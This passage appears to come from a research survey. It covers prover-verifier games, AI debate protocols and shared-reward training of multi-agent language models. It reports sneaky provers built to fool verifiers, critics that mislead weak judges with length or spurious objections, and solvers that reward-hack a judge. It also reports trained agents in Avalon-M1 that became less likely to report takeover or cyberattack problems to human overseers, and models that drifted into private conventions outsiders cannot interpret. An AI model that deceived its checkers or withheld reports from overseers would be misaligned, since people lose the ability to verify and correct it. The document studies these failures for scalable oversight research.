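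Their theorem states that if a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, the desired protocols are exactly the verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibria. If the verifier gave some wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover would submit such a solution and the verifier would incur a loss. A verifier that scored every solution correctly would have no loss, so the flawed verifier could not have been the best commitment. This argument assumes a perfect verifier is available, which is doubtful when the verifier is a small model chosen for its limited ability.

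Kirchner and colleagues state that they cannot formally guarantee finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently when the players are neural networks, which is consistent with the hardness results for min-max problems. They looked for an approximate local equilibrium instead. In each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from the initial prover and all earlier provers, then trained a new prover against that verifier. This procedure is closer to fictitious play because the verifier responds to past provers, whereas a Stackelberg leader would anticipate the next one. The convergence theorems for fictitious play cover games with opposed or shared rewards, but not this game, which combines the two.

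The reward that worked best also departs from the theorem. It gives −1 to every solution whose score is below average, whether or not the solution suits the prover's role. Training with a reward closer to the theorem worked less well, possibly because the two provers soon wrote in different styles. A verifier can then tell their solutions apart by style without learning to check the mathematics.

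To test the verifiers, the researchers trained separate sneaky provers against them, which needed more steps to succeed in later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. With a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. The failed attacks are encouraging, but better ones might still succeed.

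Seventy-five human contractors also checked the solutions, with 45 seconds for each, and made 15,983 judgements after four who did no better than chance were excluded. They became slower and less accurate on solutions from a prover trained only for correctness. By the last round of the game, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the initial model's, although the helpful prover solved more problems. The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected the result.

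The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of about 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the other.

### Separating the answer from the proof

Kim and Lee avoid this drawback by splitting the prover's task between two models. They first train a solver for correctness and freeze it. A translator then rewrites each solution in a form that the verifier can check, and earns reward for keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which has access to the correct answer, argues for a wrong one.

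They prove that the verifier-leading equilibria are exactly those in which the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. Like the earlier theorem, this one assumes that a perfect verifier is available and that the follower can find an exact best response. If the solver is wrong, the verifier should reject even a faithful translation. The training reward differs from the theorem's reward in this case, because it penalises a faithful translation that makes the wrong answer unusually convincing.

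The solver and translator were Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translator 56.9 per cent, while an ordinary prover-verifier game reached only 22.3 per cent. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8 per cent of cases, so their accuracies had to be nearly equal. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done badly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof. They report only two rounds and no human study. The experiment therefore shows that translation preserves accuracy, but it does not establish how close the verifier came to being sound.

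### Debate before a judge

Debate lets the judge hear one model's argument and another's objections to it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two debaters answer a question, take turns making short statements, and each try to win a human judge's verdict. Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would be honest in every Nash equilibrium, that self-play would find approximate equilibria, and that training would be stable around them.

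We cannot tell from the value of the game whether debaters are honest. If chance decides who speaks first, the value is one half however poor the judge is, as in a preference game. Honesty depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If every dishonest policy loses more than half its debates to some opponent, no dishonest policy can guarantee the value, so none can be part of an equilibrium. But if the judge cannot tell a good lie from the truth, lying can also be an equilibrium.

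Their experiment tested whether a judge could tell an honest player from a liar. Each player named a handwritten digit, and the two took turns revealing pixels, six in total, to an image classifier that acted as the judge. The classifier identified 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels, but the honest player won on 88.9 per cent of images. A search program chose the players' moves, so the experiment did not test whether training would converge to an equilibrium.

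In theory, debate can settle large questions by splitting them. Suppose one debater states how many primes lie below a large number and how many lie in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent points to that half. Repeating this leads to a single number, which the judge can test for primality. Irving and colleagues prove that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

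With limited computing power, an honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a product of two huge primes is itself prime, divides the possible factors into intervals, and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding which interval claim is false would require factoring the number. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes doubly-efficient debate, a protocol that avoids such obfuscated arguments. An honest debater with limited computing time can secure a minimum payoff against any opponent, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument.

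### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the opponent express uncertainty instead of having to find the mistake.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states a probability for the answer.
2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to their answers.
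3. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability for the claim was too high or too low, compared with what the new probabilities imply. It gains in proportion to the discrepancy if it is right and loses if it is wrong, and the estimator receives the opposite.
4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the process repeats with higher stakes.
5. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

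If one of q subclaims is false and neither player knows which, the estimator can give each subclaim a 1/q chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is off by only 1/q, so the prover gains little from obfuscation.

The protocol needs arguments that tolerate small errors. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρδ whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most δ. If the conclusion needs all four of its subclaims to be true, ρ = 4. If any three are enough, ρ = 2, because at least two subclaims must be wrong for the conclusion to be wrong. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability through conditional probabilities.

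The theorem for d levels of splitting shows that an honest prover with a stable argument and correct answers to its subclaims earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against an estimator of any size. It also shows that for every prover policy, some estimator keeps the prover's average payoff at or below the prover's accuracy times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. This upper bound holds even for unstable arguments, so the protocol may reject a correct argument but does not reward wrong ones. The estimator that achieves the bound may consult the prover's policy at each step of its computation, and its size grows in proportion to q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question.

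In every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader, the prover therefore answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. The prover has to lead because the proof builds the estimator in response to a fixed prover. For this result, training must leave neither player able to gain ε/ρ^(d+1) or more. With ε = 0.01, ρ = 2 and five levels, this limit is about 0.00016, while the stakes in the last round are as high as 1. Raising ρ to 4 lowers the limit to about 0.0000024. With ρ = 2, q = 4 and the hidden constants set to 1, the estimator's size is about 17 trillion times n. A smaller estimator may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not show this.

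The theorem also does not provide a training method. Its proof builds the estimator by gradient descent towards the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that nobody could run this procedure, because finding those answers would take exponential computing power. They suggest that developers judge success by the prover's payoff. But that test is valid only if the estimator is close to its best response, since a prover can also get a high payoff from a poorly trained estimator.

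### What trained debaters have reached

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both roles in a simpler debate. A solver answers a maths problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker, frozen model judges. The solver's reward is the share of eight judge votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding the critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, and accuracy stayed near that peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent.

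The result depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors.

Other training experiments have had mixed results. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Arnesen and colleagues found in 2024 that self-play training made judges more accurate. Wells and colleagues (2026) raised the solver's accuracy on maths problems, but Kenton and colleagues report that the critic in that work learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

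None of these findings shows that the debaters approached an equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues mainly measure reward, accuracy and how well the judge's verdicts match the truth. When accuracy is stable, the Nash gap may be small, but a new critic might still beat the final solver. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) starts from regret minimisation, an algorithm with an equilibrium guarantee, but its debate experiments, too, measure how often the judge picks the correct answer.

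A debate can fail even if training reaches an exact equilibrium. Suppose a judge always sides with a critic that writes 500 words. Writing 500 words is then the critic's best response to every solution, and the solver loses whatever it does. The Nash gap is zero, so further training can't help, and the developer has to change the judge or the rules. The critic's dominance in the runs without a word limit looks like this kind of failure. If the judge is sound but the critic is undertrained, wrong solutions win because the critic misses their errors, and more training may help. To tell the two failures apart, a developer can train new opponents to test for convergence and compare the judge's verdicts with known answers.

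Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, study the judge's role separately by using debaters with no debate training. On coding and logic problems, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that combines performance on correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that this is why the critic did not help, but they tested only five pairs. They suggest that developers check in advance whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

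## What happens when language models are trained on a shared reward?

In theory, training models on a shared reward should raise that reward, but it may not find the best outcome or produce models that work well with unfamiliar partners. Experiments on language models broadly support this. Shared rewards usually rise, sometimes by a large factor, and models do better with copies of themselves than with people. Several teams have also done worse than they could have because the training method gave the models noisy or misleading signals, a problem unrelated to equilibria.

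### One negotiation game with three rewards

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) make the most direct comparison of shared and opposed rewards in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. They trained GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows only its own values for the items and can score at most 10. The players exchange messages, and then each privately submits a list of the items it claims. If the two lists do not add up to exactly the items available, both score 0.

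In the mixed version, each model's reward was its own score. In the shared version it was the sum of both scores, and in the opposed version it was the model's own score minus the other's. In each of up to ten rounds of training, the model played 500 games against itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average rewards. They recruited crowdworkers to play with models trained on the shared and mixed rewards.

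| Before → after training | Shared reward | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward with a copy | 0.7 → 12.1 | 0.4 → 5.8 |
| Average reward with people | 4.6 → 11.6 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Games with a copy that ended in agreement | 6.8% → 91.0% | 6.8% → 96.4% |
| Games with people that ended in agreement | 32.7% → 64.0% | 13.3% → 76.5% |

The highest possible average was 15 for the shared reward and 7.5 for the mixed one. GPT-4 played with a copy of itself, without any training on the game, and averaged 8.8 for the shared reward and 4.3 for the mixed one.

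Most of the improvement came from learning to play the game at all. The untrained model often invented items or contradicted what it had just agreed to. In the mixed version, the trained models agreed far more often but on no better terms, since the average reward divided by the agreement rate was about 6 points per agreed game both before and after training. With the shared reward, this figure rose from about 10 to about 13 in games between copies. Self-play was also not essential. When Liao and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on games that GPT-4 had played with the shared reward, it averaged 11.0 points with people before any self-play. One or two rounds of self-play raised this to 11.7, and a third lowered it to 10.5.

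Before training, the model reached deals with people more often than with its copy, because people guided it towards a valid deal. After ten rounds, it reached deals with its copy in 91.0 per cent of games and with people in only 64.0 per cent. Part of this difference was human error, as training on the shared reward made the dialogues much longer and some people did not read the long messages in full. The average score of 11.6 with people must come from an earlier round, since even ideal deals in 64 per cent of typical games would average only about 9.6. Liao and colleagues confirm that the score with people peaked and then declined before the tenth round.

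With the opposed reward, the model learned to agree with its copy but did not improve against GPT-4, which it played 100 times after each round. It failed to reach an agreement in about 95 per cent of preliminary games with people.

The training method does not meet the conditions of the convergence theorems for zero-sum games, so this failure is not evidence against them. Copying the winner's dialogues makes the model better against its current opponent, and such updates can circle an equilibrium indefinitely. The researchers did not average the policies or use any of the corrections that make the last policy converge. They also kept tied games in which the players reached an agreement, because so few games had a positive reward. This in effect rewarded both players for agreeing.

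Agreement is also a poor measure of success in the opposed game. A player that claims every item gets everything if the other player claims nothing, and otherwise both get 0, so it can never earn less than 0. Either player can do this, so the value of the game is 0, and two players who always claim everything are in equilibrium although they never agree. A model could therefore play an equilibrium policy and still fail to reach a deal with anyone.

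### Small games with known equilibria

Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, trained Gemma 3 12B on five games with two actions per player, including the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies. The other three were:

- Stag hunt: both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer.
- Chicken: each player wants the other to swerve, and the worst outcome is that neither does.
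- Battle of the sexes: the players want to attend the same event but prefer different ones.

All of these except matching pennies are potential games, so players who take turns improving their own payoffs will reach a pure equilibrium. After training, the models chose pure equilibria much more often, and when a game had several, they tended to settle on one. But part of the training reward was 1 for the action that the equilibrium prescribed and −1 for any other, so this does not show that the models can find an equilibrium from the game's payoffs alone.

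Chicken remained difficult even when the players could exchange several rounds of messages. The players shared one set of weights, but the game's pure equilibria require them to act differently. They settled on one of these equilibria only after Huh and Mohapatra trained another language model to add short instructions to the players' prompts.

For matching pennies, the researchers also trained one player against a frozen, untrained copy of the model. The trained player earned significantly more than its opponent, so the untrained model played predictably, unlike an equilibrium policy.

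### Lazy agents

In practical systems, the members of a team usually have different roles and receive a reward only for the final result. Deciding how much each member contributed to that result is called credit assignment. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, classified 84 papers and systems. Of the 51 with an identifiable type of reward, 10 used a purely shared reward and 15 used a hybrid. The collection is selective, so these numbers do not show how common each type is in the field.

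A team with a shared reward can do badly because it has settled at a poor equilibrium, as in the climbing game. Training may also have stopped before reaching any equilibrium, either because the gradient is too noisy to follow or because the loss function optimises for something other than the reward. More samples can reduce the noise, but they won't move a team out of a poor equilibrium or correct a flawed loss.

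In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a flawed loss function in ReMA, a method that trains two language-model agents to solve maths problems together. A planner breaks the problem into steps and monitors progress, and a reasoner carries out the steps. The two agents share the same weights but have different instructions, and every turn receives credit for the final answer.

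During training, the reasoner increasingly left its turns blank or repeated what the planner had written. To measure this "lazy" behaviour, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one agent's message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. The reasoner's influence eventually fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. On the MATH500 benchmark, a team based on Qwen2.5 7B scored 75.0 per cent before training and 74.4 per cent after.

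Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the loss function, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the run. Suppose two successful runs each have an advantage of 1, but one takes two turns and the other takes six. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the two-turn run and 1/6 in the six-turn run. Training therefore reinforces a choice three times as strongly if it leads to the two-turn run. Early in training, runs with a lazy agent took fewer turns, so the bias favored them.

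The researchers claim that the bias also favours short runs when both runs fail, but it appears to do the opposite. With an advantage of −1, each turn has a weight of −1/2 in the short run and −1/6 in the long one, so training discourages the short run more. If so, the bias encourages laziness only through runs that do better than the team's other runs on the same problem.

The paper's method, Dr. MAMR, removes the division by the number of turns. It also rewards messages that influence the next message, and it lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again. The table shows average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks.

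| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and reasoner, untrained | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Planner and reasoner, trained with ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| One model, trained with GRPO | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Planner and reasoner, trained with Dr. MAMR | 58.4% | 62.5% |

The loss function explains only part of the improvement. On OlympiadBench, the 7B team scored 52.3 per cent with the full method. Restoring the division lowered this to 47.9 per cent, while removing the reward for influence lowered it to 45.3 per cent. The reward for influence has a weakness, because a misleading message can influence the next message as much as a helpful one does.

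One experiment suggests that the two ReMA agents had not reached an equilibrium. After training, Zhang and colleagues changed only the reasoner's instructions, allowing it to discard its earlier work, and accuracy rose by about 8 per cent on two of the benchmarks. One agent could therefore raise the shared reward by changing its behaviour while its partner's policy stayed fixed, which is impossible at an equilibrium. A lazy reasoner can still be part of an equilibrium on easy problems, where the planner writes a full solution and the reasoner has nothing to add.

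### Shared and individual credit

Noise becomes a more serious problem in larger teams. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies teams in which several agents answer the same question and a router picks one answer. The team earns 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. With a shared reward, every agent receives this result, including those whose answers the router did not pick. The average update then follows the gradient of the team's reward, but each agent's update also depends on randomness in all the other agents' answers.

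One alternative is to reward only the agent whose answer the router picked. Suppose there are two agents and the router picks the first with probability 0.8.

| Which answers are correct | Team's average reward | Average payment to agent 1 if only the picked agent is paid | What agent 1 adds to the team's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 1's | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 2's | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

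When both answers are correct, the team would do equally well without agent 1, yet agent 1 receives 0.8. When only agent 2 is correct, agent 1 reduces the team's reward by 0.8 but receives no penalty. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this rule trains each agent to maximise its own share of the team's reward, and that the resulting error in the gradient comes from the reward the agent takes from the others. The shares add up to the team's reward, so the rule turns a shared-reward game into a mixed one in which agents also compete to be picked.

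A better option is to give each agent the team's reward minus a baseline that does not depend on its own answer, such as an estimate of the team's reward without that answer. The feedback model's reward in WaltzRL works in a similar way. The baseline is a nonstrategic term, so subtracting it does not change the average gradient or the best responses, and the equilibria stay the same. This can therefore reduce noise but cannot remove a poor equilibrium.

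The researchers tested this on grade-school maths problems with Llama 3.2 3B, giving each agent its own small set of trainable weights. In teams of three, the choice of reward made no clear difference, and all four of the researchers' predictions for these teams were wrong. Over seven runs, average accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward and by 3.3 and 3.4 points with two kinds of individual credit.

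Nine-agent teams gave a clearer result. Before training, gradient noise with individual credit was 41 per cent of its level with the shared reward in teams of three, and 9 per cent in teams of nine. Each nine-agent team contained three untrained agents and two sets of three identical copies. Within each set, the copies learned from different rewards under the same conditions. At the three learning rates chosen in advance for the main test, the copy with individual credit ended more accurate than the copy with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At the highest of these rates, four of the ten copies trained on the shared reward lost at least 5 percentage points of accuracy, compared with none of the copies trained on individual credit.

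The nine agents answered separately, so the experiment isolates noise but does not test teamwork. The router also picked at random, which removes the bias that comes from rewarding only the picked agent. Under these conditions, that simpler rule did about as well as individual credit, with no statistically significant difference between them.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, address another source of noise. GRPO compares outputs fairly only if they all answer the same prompt. In a team, the prompt includes everything the agents have written so far, so after the first turn no two runs have the same prompt. The researchers' method, AT-GRPO, therefore samples four outputs from one agent at each turn, compares them with each other, and continues the run from the best one.

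AT-GRPO gives each agent the team's reward plus a local reward for its own task, so the reward is only partly shared. For example, when one agent writes a program and another writes tests for it, the tester earns a local reward if a correct reference program passes its tests. If each local reward depended only on that agent's own policy, the game would still be a potential game. But over several turns the agents respond to each other's work, so an agent's local reward can also depend on the other agents' policies.

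Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. On long planning tasks, a single model trained with reinforcement learning reached 14.0 to 47.0 per cent accuracy, while teams trained with AT-GRPO reached 96.0 to 99.5 per cent. Average gains were 3.9 to 7.6 per cent on coding and 9.0 to 17.9 per cent on maths. The teams differed from the single model in workflow, sampling and reward, so the comparison does not show how much the local rewards contributed.

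### One collective reward for nine agents

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in sharing reward, with no estimate of any agent's contribution. It trained an organisation in which one agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. All of them use the same 120-billion-parameter model and communicate through a message board and shared files. For each task, training compares the total rewards of 16 attempts, then gives the same advantage to every token that any agent wrote in an attempt. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2.5, had been more cautious, training only the coordinating agent and freezing the others because it was unclear how to assign credit.

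Training lasted 200 steps and used 147 task environments. Each attempt had a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five. Under a time limit, agents that divide the work well can earn more reward than one agent working alone.

Zarov and colleagues added penalties to the task reward. Agents lost reward for faulty tool calls, and the organisation lost reward if the chief executive hired fewer specialists than its budget allowed. The hiring penalty discourages the chief executive from doing everything alone and never learning to use a team. Similarly, a designer can remove a poor equilibrium from a coordination game by forbidding one action.

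During training, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work also rose, from 40 to 67 per cent, so this shared reward did not produce the withdrawal seen in ReMA.

With eight hires, the organisation outperformed a single agent with the same weights on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average score over all 16 was 3.6 points higher. On a set of advanced proof problems, it scored 39.0 per cent, compared with 23.8 for the single agent. Much of the improvement came from additional computation. A single agent that could write as many tokens as the organisation recovered about four fifths of the gain, and eight independent attempts followed by a selection step did about as well as the organisation. The organisation's clearest advantage was speed. The researchers estimate that it took about a third as long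 as the single agent with the same number of tokens.

The organisation scored lower than the single agent on two coding benchmarks, with 41.6 per cent against 48.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 23.5 against 27.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. The chief executive can always hire nobody, so an organisation at its team optimum should never do worse than a single agent. If these differences are not noise, the chief executive could have raised the score on its own by not hiring. The hiring penalty is a plausible cause, because it trained the model to hire specialists whether or not they helped.

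According to Ben-Gal and Tong's analysis, a reward shared by nine agents should produce a very noisy gradient. The scale of training may have made up for this, because each step used between 200 and 900 groups of 16 attempts, and averaging over that many attempts removes much of the noise. *Avalon-M1* therefore shows that a shared reward can be enough to train a large team, but not that it is the most efficient choice.

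The researchers also tested how the agents behaved towards human overseers. Throughout training, almost all agents refused to take harmful actions themselves. But in two of three scenarios, involving a takeover and a cyberattack, they became less likely to report problems to humans. Zarov and colleagues suggest that this happened because training never rewarded such reports, though they did not test the explanation. A team optimum is the best outcome only for what the shared reward measures, which here did not include openness with outsiders.

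### Private conventions

A team can reach its optimum and still depend on conventions that only its own members know. Suppose a task has ten equally good conventions, such as different ways to label the parts of a plan, and two agents succeed only if they use the same one. If each training run settles on a convention at random, agents from the same run always succeed together, but agents from different runs succeed only 10 per cent of the time. Every run has reached the team optimum with a Nash gap of zero, so the problem would not show up in the training reward or in a search for better responses. To detect it, a developer has to pair agents from separate runs, a test called cross-play, or pair them with people.

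The opposed version of Deal or No Deal produced such a convention. Liao and colleagues found that the model had learned to submit the items the other player should receive instead of its own. Suppose two players have agreed to divide three books, with two for the first player and one for the second. If both list their own share, the lists add up to three. If both list the other's share, the lists still add up to three, but the game gives each player the share meant for the other. If only the first player lists the other's share, both lists contain one book, the total is two, and both players score 0. The model could therefore complete deals with its copy while failing with almost everyone else.

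The researchers attribute the habit to the small number of successful games early in training, which led the model to imitate whatever those games had in common, including a misreading of the rules.

Models trained together can also develop a private language. Liao and colleagues describe earlier work in which such models drifted away from ordinary language. In 2017, Satwik Kottur and colleagues found that agents invented ways of communicating that people could not interpret. The same year, Mike Lewis and colleagues alternated reinforcement learning on Deal or No Deal with training on human dialogues to prevent such drift. A KL penalty serves the same purpose, because it penalizes codes that the reference model would rarely write.

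GPT-3.5 showed no comparable drift after ten rounds of self-play on the shared reward, and its scores with people more than doubled. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to come to depend on its copy, and that stronger language models may resist drift better. They also suggest that playing with a copy may resemble playing with a varied population, because these models learned from text by many different people.

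Huh and Mohapatra ran a cross-play test with their matrix games. Models from separate training runs still reached the intended outcomes when paired with each other, and so did trained models paired with untrained ones. This was an easy test, because all the models started from the same version of Gemma, training rewarded the same target outcomes, and the players could exchange two rounds of messages before acting. In the game of chicken, they also received the added instructions. The results show that models can agree on a convention when they can discuss it, but not that they would share one without discussion.

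### Copies that cannot communicate

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models one-shot games with no messages or history, and told each model that the other players were running the same model. The models had no training on the games, so the results show what conventions copies of a model already have.

In the two-player games, each player had between two and ten actions. A score of 1 means that the players reached the highest joint payoff, −1 the lowest, and 0 the same payoff as the worst symmetric equilibrium. Beating that equilibrium can be easy. In the 10/2 coordination game, two players who always choose B earn 2 each, slightly more than the 5/3 they would earn at the mixed equilibrium, so they would score about 0.04.

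Copies of a model did well when they had to choose the same action. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the joint optimum in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. Many of the other 11 models, all open-weight with 1 to 14 billion parameters, also beat the equilibrium in games that reward matching, and larger models were not consistently better. Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the action labels to make sure the models were not just picking the first option.

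The open-weight models did worst when the players had to choose different actions, and several scored below −0.5, where 0 is the score for choosing at random. In a game with two actions that pays 1 for choosing differently and 0 otherwise, −0.5 means that the players chose the same action three quarters of the time. Models that reason in the same way tend to find the same answer, which helps when the players have to match but lowers their score when they have to differ.

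As in the two-bin game, copies with identical prompts have identical policies, so they cannot solve this problem reliably. GPT-5.6 Luna nevertheless came close to the optimum, so the two prompts must have differed. The copies most likely used their positions as Player 1 and Player 2 to decide which would do what.

Coordination became less reliable in games between two teams of two or three agents. Sinishaw and colleagues tested only the open-weight models in these games because of cost. With two actions, only a few models scored above the equilibrium in most types of game. With three actions, almost every score fell below it. DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B, the two strongest models in the two-action team games, remained clearly above the equilibrium only in games where each team had to get a target number of agents to choose the same action. In the two-player games, adding actions made little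 difference. The researchers suggest that a model with one partner has to predict only one other choice, whereas a model in a team has to predict how several teammates will split among the actions.
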